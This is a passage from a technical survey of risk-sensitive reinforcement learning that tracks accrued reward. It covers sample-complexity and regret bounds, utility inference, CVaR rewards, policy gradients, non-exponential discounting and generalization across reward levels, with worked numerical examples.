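In practice the learner has to use its own estimate of V_{t+1}. Its error at one step is then at most e plus its largest error at the next step, so over H steps the error is at most He. To estimate the optimal value to within ε, the learner needs e = ε/H, and so

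n = (H²/2ε²) · ln(2SAHM/δ)

samples per state-action pair. The number of levels appears only inside the logarithm.

The table gives the results for S = 5, A = 2, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The last column is for a learner that treats every pair (s, y) as an unrelated state and draws new samples for each.

| Levels of y | Samples per state-action pair | Total, sharing samples across levels | Total, treating levels as unrelated |
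|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41,500 | 415,000 | 415,000 |
| 1,000 | 76,000 | 760,000 | 760 million |
| 1,000,000 | 110,500 | 1.1 million | 1.1 trillion |

Increasing the number of levels from 1 to 1,000 less than doubles the data needed by a learner that shares samples. A standard learning algorithm that receives (s, y) as its state, with no information about how y works, needs the amount of data shown in the last column.

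With few states, the learner can remove M from the formula altogether by estimating the probability of every set of next states. Five states have 30 such sets, not counting the empty set and the set of all five. If the learner has the probability of each set right to within e, it also has the average of every function between 0 and 1 right to within e, including the value function at every level of y. The required number of samples is then

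n = (H²/2ε²) · ln((2^S − 2)SA/δ)

In the example, the second formula gives about 43,500 samples per pair, even with infinitely many levels. It also holds for discontinuous utilities, as long as the learner can compute the plan exactly. The first formula is better when there are many states. With 1,000 states and 1,000 levels, and everything else unchanged, its logarithm is about 20, compared with about 704 in the second.

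The second method also gives a stronger guarantee about the plan. The learner picks the plan that looks best in its estimated model, but that plan may look best partly because of errors in the data. The second method bounds the error for all plans at once, so the chosen plan falls short of the optimum by at most twice that bound. Four times as many samples, about 174,000 per pair, therefore guarantee a plan within 0.1 of the optimum.

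### Bounds for learning with a simulator

*Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Process and Learning under General Utility Functions* (Wu and Xu, 2023) analyses this kind of learner for general utility functions. Its algorithm divides accrued reward into a grid and runs a modified value iteration on that grid. The paper allows random rewards, and the same reasoning holds because a sampled pair of next state and reward also applies at every level of accrued reward.

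Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, prove a much smaller bound for known, deterministic costs between 0 and 1. Their learner uses the observed frequencies as the model and finds the best policy for it. Each step contributes U(y + r) − U(y), the same reward that Ávila Pires and colleagues use in the undiscounted case.

The table compares total sample counts, omitting constants and logarithms. To put the earlier derivation on the same scale, the table uses a range of LH for U instead of 1 and counts separate samples for each time step, in case the transition probabilities change over time.

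| Result | Task | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Xu | Find a near-optimal policy | SAH⁷L²/ε² |
| Hoeffding derivation above | Estimate the optimal value | SAH⁵L²/ε² |
| Chávez and Li | Find a near-optimal policy | SAH⁴L²/ε² |
| Chávez and Li | Evaluate a given policy | SAH³L²/ε² |
| Best possible rate, risk-neutral | Find a near-optimal policy | SAH⁴/ε² |

Chávez and Li improve on the Hoeffding derivation by using variances. The Hoeffding derivation bounds the error at each step as if the agent's whole utility depended on that step, then adds up the H errors. But a run has only one final utility, and the agent's uncertainty about it shrinks gradually. The variances from the separate steps add up to the variance of the final utility, which is at most of order L²H². A typical step therefore contributes a variance of about L²H, and an average of n samples is off by about L√(H/n). Over H steps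 the errors add up to at most about LH√(H/n), which falls below ε once n reaches about L²H³/ε². Each state-action pair needs this many samples at each of the H time steps, which gives the total in the table.

Evaluating a given policy takes fewer samples because errors at different steps partly cancel. A learner that chooses its policy from the same data cannot rely on this cancellation, because it tends to choose a policy whose value the errors inflate.

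The evaluation result assumes that the policy's action probabilities change gradually with y. Optimal policies usually switch abruptly, as at B, where the square-root agent changes from the sure 4 to the gamble at y = 2.25. Chávez and Li therefore randomize near the switch, where the options are almost equally good. At y = 2, for example, the gamble's expected utility is only 0.010 below that of the sure 4, so choosing it some of the time loses very little utility. A smoother policy loses more utility, but the sample count grows only logarithmically with the steepness that remains. Chávez and Li note that a learner could drop the assumption by estimating the whole distribution of next states accurately, as in the second method above, but this would add a factor of S to the sample count.

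For the expected return, the Lipschitz constant L is 1 and the bound matches the best possible risk-neutral rate. No method can improve on the bound's powers of S, A, H, L and ε for all utilities with Lipschitz constant L, because these include U(x) = Lx. Learning this utility to within ε is the same as learning the expected return to within ε/L, which takes L² times as many samples. In this setting, an agent that has to track accrued reward therefore needs at most L² times as many samples as a risk-neutral agent, up to logarithmic factors.

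Wu and Xu's bound is larger by a factor of H³, which is 1,000 for a ten-step run. This factor compares proven bounds, so Wu and Xu's algorithm would not necessarily need 1,000 times as many samples on a real problem.

L can matter more than the number of levels. Chávez and Li also cover objectives that require searching over a family of utilities, such as CVaR, which requires a search over thresholds. The search adds few samples, but the shortfall utility for the worst fraction α has a slope of 1/α. For the worst 5% of outcomes, L is therefore 20, and the general bound is 400 times the risk-neutral one. Intuitively, the bound is larger because few of the agent's samples show the outcomes that the objective depends on.

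When an objective has no Lipschitz constant, the number of samples needed can grow at a different rate. Chávez and Li study agents that minimize the worst expected cost over all distributions within some distance of the true one. For some measures of distance, the number of samples may not grow as 1/ε², and for others the problem becomes statistically intractable.

Chávez and Li share data more widely in control problems with continuous states. In these problems the next state is a function of the current state, the action and random noise, and the noise has the same distribution for every state and action. One observation of the noise can therefore be used for every state and action, as well as every level of y. Finding a near-optimal policy takes about H⁵L²/ε² samples, with no factor for the number of states or actions.

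These bounds all concern the return of the whole run. Mortensen and Talebi study the nested objective instead in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*.

### Learning from complete runs

Without a simulator, the learner must act in the environment and observes only the states it reaches. Researchers measure its progress by regret, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the optimal one over K runs. If regret grows as √K, the average shortfall per run shrinks as 1/√K, so the learner needs four times as many runs to halve it.

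Bastani and colleagues prove the first regret bound for weighted averages of quantiles. Before each run, their learner plans with an optimistic model. To build it, the learner starts from the observed frequencies, subtracts a margin from the probability of each next state, and moves that probability to an imaginary state that yields the maximum reward of 1 at every remaining step. It also shifts the estimated reward distributions upwards. The margins for a state-action pair shrink as the learner visits it more often.

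Rarely tried actions therefore look attractive. The learner loses nothing by trying a good one, and if it tries a bad one, the extra data lowers the estimate and the learner soon stops choosing that action.

The learner counts visits to each state and action, whatever its accrued reward was at the time, so the number of levels does not appear in the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most

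4H^{3/2} · L_G · S · √(5SAK · ln(4SAK/δ))

where L_G is the largest weight that the objective places on any part of the distribution, and equals 1/α for CVaR. (The paper's introduction has H² and A in place of H^{3/2} and √A, but the proof supports the smaller powers.) The bound counts only data. Bastani and colleagues assume that the learner has a method for solving the enlarged problem, which it must do again before every run.

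The bound's √K growth is the best possible, because the objectives it covers include the expected return, which already requires that growth. The bound is weaker in the other quantities than the best risk-neutral bound that Bastani and colleagues cite, which grows as H√(SAK). Their bound is larger by a factor of S√H for an objective with L_G = 1. They attribute one factor of √S to subtracting the same margin from every next state and another to estimating the reward distributions, and think that more careful methods could remove both.

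The bound is also far too large to predict how long learning takes. With S = 5, A = 2, H = 10, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a run's total reward is at most 10, but the bound on average regret stays above 10 until the learner has completed about 19 million runs.

In one experiment, the algorithm needed only 40 runs to learn. The agent had to cross a frozen lake by one of four paths of equal length. Each path had a different reward at the end and a different risk of slipping into a hole, which gave no reward. The objective was to maximize the average reward over the worst 33% of outcomes.

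| Reward at the end | Chance of success | Expected return | Average over the worst 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.729 | 4.37 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 3.24 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The comparison algorithm UCBVI, which also explores optimistically but maximizes the expected return, did not converge to the best path for this objective. The table explains why. The path that pays 6 has the highest expected return, and an agent that settles on it adds about 0.62 to its regret in every run. A learner with the right objective but no optimism did worse than UCBVI. (Bastani and colleagues list the path that pays 6 as the best one for the worst 40% of outcomes. With these numbers, the path that pays 4 is better until the fraction reaches about 43%.)

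This experiment tests exploration but not the use of accrued reward. The paths give reward only at the end, so the agent has accrued none while it still has a choice.

Wu and Xu also give an optimistic algorithm for general utilities and prove a lower bound on any algorithm's regret in the risk-sensitive setting. Their algorithm's regret is within a small polynomial factor of this bound.

### Inferring a utility function from behaviour

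In all of this work, the learner knows U and has to learn about the environment. Lazzati and Metelli study the reverse problem, in which the learner observes an agent that maximizes E[U(return)], knows the agent's rewards, and tries to recover U. They fix the scale of U by setting U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H.

More demonstrations in the same environment may not be enough to identify U. Suppose an agent at B takes the sure 4 with nothing in hand and gambles with 16 in hand. Both √x and ln(1 + x) fit these choices, so watching the agent repeat them would not show which utility it has. The two utilities lead to different choices if the sure reward is 2.4 instead of 4. With nothing in hand, the gamble is worth a sure 2.50 under √x, so the agent would gamble, and a sure 2.32 under ln(1 + x), so it would take the 2.4.

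Lazzati and Metelli prove that this ambiguity matters in practice, because two utilities that both explain an agent's behaviour in one MDP can predict different behaviour when the transition probabilities or the rewards change. In an environment without randomness, demonstrations provide no information about U, since every increasing utility leads the agent to the highest return. Demonstrations from several environments reduce the ambiguity. At B, for example, varying the sure reward would show how large it must be before the agent prefers it to the gamble, which is how much the gamble is worth to that agent.

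A candidate utility fits if the demonstrator's expected utility equals the highest that any policy could achieve, and estimating these two quantities takes very different amounts of data. With 185 demonstrated runs, an observer can estimate the demonstrator's expected utility to within 0.1 with 95% probability, for every increasing utility between 0 and 1 at once. This follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in an estimated distribution, and 185 runs are enough for any number of states, actions or steps.

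The highest achievable utility depends on policies that the demonstrator never followed, so the observer also has to learn the transition probabilities. In the earlier example with five states, 43,500 simulator samples per pair are enough to estimate the highest utility to within 0.1. The same samples work for every candidate utility at once, because the error bound holds for every function of the next state. If the estimates of the highest utility and the demonstrator's utility are both accurate to within 0.1, the observer can safely reject a candidate only when the demonstrator appears to fall more than 0.2 short of the optimum.

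Lazzati and Metelli give two algorithms for this problem, CATY-UL and TRACTOR-UL, and prove that both are efficient with finite data. They leave open the harder problem of learning the rewards and the utility together.

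## Training with function approximation, 2022 to 2026

Most of the algorithms above store a separate value for every pair (s, y) in a table. This is impossible when s is a camera image and wasteful when y can take thousands of values, so researchers replace the table with a parametric model, usually a neural network. The network takes s and y as inputs and outputs either the value of each action or the probability of choosing it.

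An agent with a table and a known model can compute each value exactly, so it does not matter when in the run the utility arrives. A network learns from noisy samples, and adjusting its output at one level of y also changes its output at other levels. The size and timing of the reward signal therefore affect how well the network learns, even when they do not change which policy is best.

### Paying utility one step at a time

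The most direct reward for the enlarged MDP is zero until the run ends and then U(y). After a run of 1,000 steps, the learner has to work out which of its actions were responsible for that one number. This difficulty is called credit assignment.

The learner can instead receive the change in utility at every step, which is the reward that Ávila Pires and colleagues use in the undiscounted case:

U(y + r) − U(y)

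If y_t is the accrued reward after t steps, the rewards for the whole run add up to

[U(y_1) − U(y_0)] + [U(y_2) − U(y_1)] + … + [U(y_H) − U(y_{H−1})] = U(y_H) − U(y_0)

With y_0 = 0, the sum is the final utility minus U(0). Since U(0) is the same for every policy, subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best.

In the two-step example with the square-root utility, when the coin flip gives 16, the agent now gets a reward of √16 = 4 immediately. At B with y = 16, the sure 4 gives a reward of √20 − √16 ≈ 0.472. The gamble gives either 0 or √26 − √16 ≈ 1.099, which averages 0.550. At y = 0 the rewards equal the utilities in the original example, so an agent that maximizes them makes the right choice at both values of y.

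At y = 16, the two actions have values of 4.472 and 4.550 if the reward is U(y), received at the end, and 0.472 and 0.550 under the other reward. The gap is 0.077 in both cases, but it is a much larger share of the smaller values. A network whose predictions are off by up to 2% could therefore rank the actions wrongly in the first case but not in the second.

Giving the agent the change in utility as a reward at each step helps only if the original rewards are spread over the run. In Bastani and colleagues' frozen-lake experiment, each path gave its reward at the end, so every earlier change in utility would be zero.

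The changes can also become very large if the slope of U is unbounded. With U(x) = −x² and y = 100, a reward of 1 changes utility by −201. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) face the same problem with constraints in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*. Their agent maximizes its average reward while keeping the average of a second quantity above zero. They add the accumulated constraint violation to the state and penalize that violation, subtracting each step's increase in the penalty from the reward. The penalty is quadratic for small violations and linear for large ones, so its slope and each reward are bounded. The penalties cancel across steps as the utilities do above. Yu and colleagues prove that in the tabular setting, regret and total violation over T steps both grow no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. Bounded rewards are also useful for training networks.

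### CVaR in endless runs

An endless run has no last step at which to pay U(y). For CVaR, Bäuerle and Ott fix a threshold and minimize the expected shortfall from it. In terms of the stock w, with a starting stock of minus the threshold, their recursion is

v(s, w) = γ · max over a of E[v(s′, (w + r)/γ)]

The right-hand side has no reward term, so the utility enters only through the initial guess. The correct guess is the utility itself, v(s, w) = min(w, 0). An initial guess of zero, the usual choice for a learner, stays at zero. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that zero is the only bounded solution. The true value is unbounded, because the expected shortfall grows without limit as w falls.

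Muni and colleagues add a reward at each step:

min(w + r, 0) − min(w, 0)

This is the amount by which r reduces the shortfall. With the threshold of 10 from the earlier CVaR example, the agent starts with a stock of −10. It receives 10 if the coin gives 16 and nothing if the coin gives 0. After a 0, the sure reward at B yields 4, while the gamble yields 5 on average.

The general formula of Ávila Pires and colleagues gives the same reward for this utility, because γ · min(w′, 0) equals min(w + r, 0) when w′ is the next stock. Muni and colleagues also analyze what happens when the learner starts from an arbitrary bounded guess. Each update shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, so the values converge to the correct ones.

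Their result also limits the range of w that a model has to cover. If rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, the value stops changing once w is above r_max/(1 − γ) or below −r_max/(1 − γ). Above the upper limit, the agent cannot miss its target, so the value is zero. Below the lower limit, the agent cannot reach the target, so every reward reduces the shortfall in full and the value is the highest expected return.

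Muni and colleagues compute with the stock rounded to a grid of width Δ. They assume that no reward is positive, which a designer can arrange by subtracting a constant from every reward. Rounding down then gives a lower bound on the best CVaR and rounding up gives an upper bound, each within γΔ/((1 − γ)α) of the true value, where α is the fraction of outcomes the agent averages over. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and r_max = 1, the grid needs about 36,000 levels to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

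They also give a version of Q-learning, which learns action values from experience without a model. After each move, the learner updates the value at every grid level, since one observed move gives information about all of them. To converge, the learner must keep trying every action in every state, but not at every level of the stock.

Muni and colleagues tested both methods on a robot crossing a grid. The robot received a reward of −1 for each step and −10 for entering a crater, and it sometimes slipped in the wrong direction. With 5,000 levels, a single training run gave policies for every α from 0.01 to 1. At small α, these policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy, and the robot entered fewer craters as α fell. Q-learning closely matched planning with a known model except for α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route switches from a short corridor to a longer, safer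 path. The experiments show that the new reward leads to the right policies, but because they used tables, they don't show how much faster a neural network would learn with it.

### Guarantees that carry over from standard algorithms

For a fixed U, the enlarged problem is an ordinary expected-reward MDP. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can run on it, and the algorithm's guarantee applies if the enlarged MDP meets its assumptions. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, extend this to the optimized certainty equivalents, the wider family that includes CVaR:

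max over k of { k + E[u(return − k)] }

The family also includes exponential utility and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. As with CVaR, the learner has to choose the threshold k as well as a policy.

Their method uses an optimistic algorithm, whose estimate V̂(k) of the best achievable E[u(return − k)] is at least the true value V(k) for every k. Before each run, the learner picks the threshold k̂ that maximizes k + V̂(k) and follows the algorithm's policy for it. If k* is the truly best threshold, then

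best objective = k* + V(k*) ≤ k* + V̂(k*) ≤ k̂ + V̂(k̂)

The first inequality holds because the estimate is optimistic, and the second because k̂ maximizes the estimated objective. The learner's policy scores at least k̂ plus the policy's value at k̂, so it falls short of the best objective by at most V̂(k̂) minus that value. A standard regret guarantee for an optimistic algorithm already bounds the sum of these differences over K runs.

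The regret for the risk-sensitive objective is therefore at most the standard algorithm's regret times the largest absolute value of u on the relevant range. If returns are scaled to between 0 and 1, this factor is 1 for the expected return, 1/α for CVaR and 1 + c for the mean minus c times the variance. For exponential utility with risk aversion λ, it is (e^λ − 1)/λ, which is about 29 at λ = 5.

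The standard guarantee must hold on the enlarged MDP for any sequence of starting thresholds, because the learner may choose a new threshold before each run. Model-based algorithms for tabular MDPs meet this requirement, since adding y gives them no new transition probabilities to estimate. Algorithms for large state spaces assume that the MDP has some structure, and adding y can destroy that structure.

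### Whether a low-rank MDP stays low-rank

An MDP has low rank if a small number d of features describes all its transitions:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

where φ and μ are lists of d numbers. There may be infinitely many states, but a learner only has to deal with d directions. In a linear MDP, the learner also knows φ, and rewards are linear in it.

Wang and colleagues point out that the enlarged MDP need not have low rank. The simplest example has one state and one action, with a reward of 1 at every step. The original transition matrix is the single number 1, so it has rank 1. Once the state includes y, y = 0 leads to y = 1, y = 1 leads to y = 2, and so on. Each of M starting levels leads to a different next level, so the transition matrix has rank M.

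If the reward depends only on s and a, the rank is at most d times the number of possible next levels. This bound follows from giving each next level its own copy of the d features and switching on only the copy for y + r. Transitions and a final reward of U(y + r) are both linear in the copied features. A linear MDP with known rewards therefore stays linear, but it can need M times as many features, which correspondingly weakens any guarantee that depends on the number of features.

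The original features are still useful. For a next total y′ = y + r, the expected value of the next state is

E[V(s′, y′)] = φ(s, a) · θ(y′)

where θ(y′) is the sum of μ(s′)V(s′, y′) over next states. The value is linear in the original features, with weights that depend on y′. If U has Lipschitz constant L, so does V as a function of y′, and under the usual scaling of the features a change of c in y′ moves θ by at most √d · L · c. Nearby totals therefore need similar weights, which a smooth parametric model can exploit. Adding y as one more linear input would not be enough, because the weights on the other features have to change with it.

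Wang and colleagues compare two kinds of algorithm. Rep-UCB learns the original low-rank transitions and calculates the changes in y directly. Its total shortfall is of order H³Ad²√K times the factor for u and does not depend on M. GOLF is model-free, meaning it learns values without learning transitions. Its bound grows as √M, so it needs about 1,000 times as many runs with 1,000 possible totals as with one for the same average guarantee.

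GOLF also requires completeness, meaning that applying the recursion to any function in the learner's model class must give another function in the class. This is hard to satisfy when y is an input. At B with the square-root utility, the recursion turns √y into the larger of √(y + 4) and ½√y + ½√(y + 10), which has a kink at y = 2.25. The class must contain that curve and the curves that further updates produce from it.

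A model-free method is still useful when the transitions are too complicated to learn, as with a robot whose camera view includes traffic it cannot influence. GOLF's bound depends on the number of situations the robot can affect, however complicated the background is, and Wang and colleagues use it to prove the first risk-sensitive guarantees for problems of this kind. The guarantees cover only the amount of data needed. GOLF searches over every value function consistent with its observations, and no computationally efficient way to do this is known in general.

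### Policy gradients on the enlarged state

A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the parameters of the policy directly. After each run, it makes the chosen actions more likely in proportion to how well the run went. With a wealth-dependent policy π, the direction of the adjustment is the average over runs of

sum over t of ∇ log π(a_t | s_t, y_t, t) · U(return)

where ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes action a_t more likely. Replacing U(return) with U(return) − U(y_t), the sum of the utility changes from step t onwards, leaves the average the same, because the agent has already accrued y_t when it chooses a_t.

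Subtracting U(y_t) can greatly reduce the noise. Suppose the agent is at B with y = 16 and currently gambles half the time. The variance of the adjustment is about 50 times as large with U(return) as with U(return) − U(y_t), so the learner needs about 50 times as many visits for an equally precise estimate. Many policy-gradient algorithms instead subtract a learned estimate of the state's value, which reduces the noise even more in this example once the estimate is accurate.

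Policy-gradient algorithms do not deliberately explore, so Wang and colleagues start each run at a threshold drawn uniformly from the M possible totals, which makes their bound M times as large. The natural policy gradient is a policy-gradient algorithm that rescales each step. With exact values and a table of action probabilities, its total shortfall is of order MH times the factor for u, however many rounds it runs, so its average shortfall over K rounds shrinks as 1/K.

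The algorithms were tested on a problem much like the two-step example. The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 0.75 and nothing otherwise. It aims to maximize the average of the worst quarter of returns. The best policy gambles after a 0 and takes the sure reward after a 1, which scores 0.75. A policy that uses only the current state, without the reward accrued so far, scores at most 0.5.

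| Objective | Optimistic algorithm | Natural policy gradient | Best state-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over worst quarter | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Average over worst half | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Mean minus variance | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Mean minus twice the variance | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Exponential utility, λ = 1 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

These results used tables, but Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks for the worst-quarter objective with three policy-gradient algorithms. All three levelled off at a state-only policy after about 2,000 steps, then reached a score of 0.75 after about 8,000. Stopping training when the score first levels off could therefore miss the benefit of y entirely.

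The way y was input to the network also affected training. When the policy network received the remaining budget as a plain number, training was less stable and often diverged. Wang and colleagues instead gave it a separate on/off input for each possible budget, which is practical here because there are few possible budgets. The action-value network worked well with a plain number, probably because values change gradually with the budget. The best action can switch abruptly, as it does at B, and separate inputs make such switches easier to represent. However, if a budget never comes up in training, the weights for its input are never learned.

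Lepel and Barakat derive a policy gradient for cumulative prospect theory, where distorted probabilities rule out dynamic programming. For gains, it replaces U(return) with ψ(return), where

ψ(x) = ∫ from 0 to U(x) of g′(P(U(return) > v)) dv

and g is the function that distorts probabilities. Losses add a similar term with a minus sign. Without distortion, g′ is 1 and ψ(x) = U(x). With it, each extra bit of utility counts for more where g is steep, which depends on how likely the current policy is to exceed that level. The learner estimates these probabilities by sorting the returns from a batch of runs.

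The formula reproduces the result of the earlier example, which had linear utility, g(p) = √p, and a choice between a sure 6 and an even chance of 0 or 10. When the agent gambles with probability 8/13, ψ(0) = 0, ψ(6) = 3.61 and ψ(10) = 7.21. The gamble's average ψ is 3.61, equal to ψ(6), so the gradient is zero at the best mixture.

The number of samples needed to estimate the gradient accurately grows only logarithmically with the number of policy parameters, which suits neural networks. But Lepel and Barakat prove convergence only to points where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best policies overall.

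### Discounting that is not exponential

Exponential discounting reduces a reward's weight by the same factor for each step of delay, but people often seem more impatient about a delay that starts now than about an equal delay that starts later. Hyperbolic discounting is a common model of this behavior. It gives a reward after t steps the weight d_t = 1/(1 + t). A person with these weights prefers $1 now to $1.10 one step later, but prefers $1.10 after 366 steps to $1 after 365.

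*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) extends distributional dynamic programming to any non-increasing weights d_t on the reward at step t. The agent has to track the state s, the stock w and the time step. The stock is now the starting amount plus all weighted rewards so far, divided by d_t, and after a reward r it becomes (w + r) · d_t/d_{t+1}. The agent needs the time step because the ratio d_{t+1}/d_t changes. Under hyperbolic discounting, it is 1/2 at t = 0 and 10/11 at t = 9.

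The agent compares actions by the distribution of d_t(w + G), where G is the future return measured in current units. As when the agent tracks z, the objective does not have to be indifferent to γ, so it can be an exponential utility or a mean-variance objective. For expected utility, y and t provide the same information, with d_t in the role of z. Finite-horizon policies already use the time step, so general discounting doesn't require them to track anything more.

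Moghimi and colleagues use a small example to show that risk and time preferences interact. An agent on a grid heads for one of six targets, and more distant targets take longer to reach. The two amounts in each cell of the table are equally likely.

| Agent | Best target, exponential with γ = 0.8 | Best target, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 70 or 0 after 4 moves | 40 or 0 after 2 moves |
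| Exponential utility, λ = 0.5 | 40 or 10 after 6 moves | 70 or 20 after 10 moves |
| Exponential utility, λ = 1.5 | Sure 20 after 8 moves | 40 or 30 after 12 moves |

Compared with exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents choose more distant ones. It penalizes short delays more and long delays less, so it favours the nearest gamble and the distant targets with a high minimum reward.

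Endless runs need a further restriction, since the weights 1/(1 + t) add up to infinity. Moghimi and colleagues cap d_{t+1}/d_t at a number below 1, which makes discounting exponential from some point on. For exponential utility, they also show that the agent can switch to a risk-neutral policy after n steps with a loss of at most

λ · (range of rewards × sum of weights from step n on)² / 8

The square appears because the risk penalty depends on the variance of future reward. With λ = 1, rewards between 0 and 1, and exponential weights with γ = 0.9, 34 steps are enough to keep the loss below 0.01. CVaR does not approach risk neutrality in this way, because an agent that has passed the CVaR threshold can become indifferent to all later rewards.

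For larger problems, the method approximates hyperbolic weights by a mixture of exponential ones, using the identity 1/(1 + t) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of γ^t dγ. A network predicts a return distribution for each of several discount factors, and the agent combines them. An earlier method by William Fedus and colleagues (2019) weighted the predictions the same way at every step, as if each step were the start of a new run. Moghimi and colleagues multiply each prediction's weight by γ^t and rescale the weights, so high discount factors count for more as the run goes on. They combine the distributions by adding matching quantiles. This always gives the correct mean, but the full distribution is exact only if the returns for different discount factors rise and fall together.

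In one experiment, an investor could pay for one goal halfway through the run and another at the end. In a 30-period run where the late goal was worth twice as much as the early one, a risk-neutral investor was substantially more likely to pay for the early goal under hyperbolic discounting than under exponential discounting. A strongly risk-averse investor usually paid for the early goal under either kind of discounting.

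Moghimi and colleagues then compared their method with the version that restarts the clock at every step, on 50 Atari games with hyperbolic discounting. They trained each agent three times per game, for 40 million frames per run. Their method did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18% and a mean of 40%. Both versions used the same discount function, so the comparison tests how the agent handles time, not whether tracking accrued reward helps. They also gave the time step to an agent that restarts the clock, to check whether that input alone explained the improvement, and their method still did considerably better.

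## Acting well at unfamiliar levels of accrued reward, 2025 to 2026

A table has no entry for a level of accrued reward y that the agent never computed, whereas a neural network gives an output at every level, including those that never came up in training. The output looks the same whether or not any data supports it. Its accuracy at an unfamiliar level depends partly on how quickly the correct values change with y in the given problem, and partly on how the agent trained.

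### How fast the optimal value can change

Nearby levels have similar optimal values if U has Lipschitz constant L and y has no effect on the next state or reward. To see why, take two agents in the same state at the same time, one with y in hand and the other with y + d. The richer agent can ignore the extra d and follow the poorer agent's best policy for the rest of the run. Its future reward then has the same distribution as the poorer agent's. If both have the same luck, their final totals differ by exactly d and their utilities by at most Ld, so the richer agent's optimal value is at most Ld below the poorer agent's. The poorer agent can copy the richer one in the same way, by pretending to hold d more. Together these give

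|V_t(s, y + d) − V_t(s, y)| ≤ L · d

If U is increasing, copying loses at most Ld compared with the copier's own best policy. For example, the agent with more accrued reward gets at least V_t(s, y) by copying and cannot get more than V_t(s, y) + Ld with any policy. An agent trained on runs that started with up to 50 in accrued reward could therefore start with 53, act throughout as if it had started with 50, and lose at most 3L. A network does not do this by itself, so the designer would have to build it in.

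By the same reasoning, if U is increasing, an action that is better than another by g at one level of accrued reward stays better at every level within g/L. The actual range can be much wider. At state B in the two-step example, the square-root agent prefers the gamble by 0.077 at y = 16. The slope of the square root is at most about 0.127 between y = 15.4 and y = 16, which guarantees that the gamble stays better down to about y = 15.4, but it actually stays better down to y = 2.25.

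Moghimi and colleagues use the Lipschitz property to show that searching over a grid of starting stocks with width δ adds at most (1 + L)δ/2 to the agent's loss. In their investment experiment, the grid divided a range of 4,000 into 201 intervals. For an investor who maximizes the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, L is 10, so the grid could increase the loss by up to about 110.

The bound fails if y affects what happens next. Suppose a gate with a reward of 100 behind it opens only for agents that have accrued at least 10. Even with U(x) = x, the value jumps from just under 10 to 110 at y = 10, and an agent that has accrued 9.99 gains nothing by copying one with 10.

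### A curve that bends upwards

The value function can fail to be concave even when U is concave, as the piecewise linear example showed. With U(x) = √x, the gamble at B becomes better than the sure reward of 4 once y exceeds 2.25. At that point the slope of the value function at B jumps from 0.200 to 0.238, so the curve has a convex kink.

Forcing a network to be concave in y would rule out the correct value function, so it is not a safe way to extend the network to new levels. Predicting a value for each action is safer, because each action's curve is smooth at B and the switch happens where the two curves cross. This helps only with the last decision, because one step earlier the curves for the actions already contain the kink from B.

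The slopes of the curves also differ by only 0.038 where they cross, so an error of 0.01 in the difference between the two actions moves the switch by about a quarter of a unit of reward. Such an error does little harm near the switch, where the two actions are almost equally good, but it can matter more far above the switch.

### Why small errors reverse choices

As y grows, the square root flattens and the difference between the actions shrinks.

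| Accrued reward y | Utility of the sure 4 | Expected utility of the gamble | Difference | Gamble's advantage in units of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.472 | 4.550 | 0.077 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 10.198 | 10.244 | 0.046 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 31.686 | 31.702 | 0.016 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 100.020 | 100.025 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

A network that predicts each utility to within 0.03 always chooses correctly at y = 16 but may choose wrongly at y = 100. The last column shows that, measured by certainty equivalents, mistakenly taking the sure 4 loses the agent more at y = 10,000 than at y = 16.

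The designer can undo this shrinkage by subtracting U(y) from each value and dividing the result by the slope of U at y. The differences in the table then become 0.62, 0.92, 0.99 and 1.00. Moghimi and colleagues use a similar rescaling to prove that, late in a discounted run, an agent with a smooth, strictly increasing utility ranks its actions almost as a risk-neutral agent would, as long as the slope of the utility stays above some positive number.

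Rescaling cannot help where the utility is flat, as it is for CVaR once the agent has passed its threshold. Moghimi and colleagues give an example from their grid with six targets, where the agent maximizes the average over the worst tenth of outcomes under hyperbolic discounting. One target gives a sure 20 after eight moves, and another gives 30 or 40 after twelve. Discounting reduces the 20 to 2.5, the 30 to 2.5 and the 40 to 3.33. The more distant target is never worse and is better half the time, yet both score 2.5 on this measure. During training, such a tie gives the network no signal about which action to prefer. Moghimi and colleagues recommend breaking the tie by adding a small weight on the expected return.

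### Training at levels the agent did not visit

An agent can train at many levels of accrued reward y without visiting them all, for the same reason that a tabular learner can share samples across levels. The learner stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) once and uses it to train the network at any y, with y + r as the next level. If the network learns from changes in utility, the learner must also recompute those changes for each y.

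In deep reinforcement learning, changing such labels afterwards is called relabelling, and it originated in work on agents that pursue goals. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the original method, hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017. When a run misses its goal, the learner stores the run again, replacing the goal with a state the agent did reach. This is valid because the goal does not affect how the environment behaves. The method also requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn about one policy from data that another produced.

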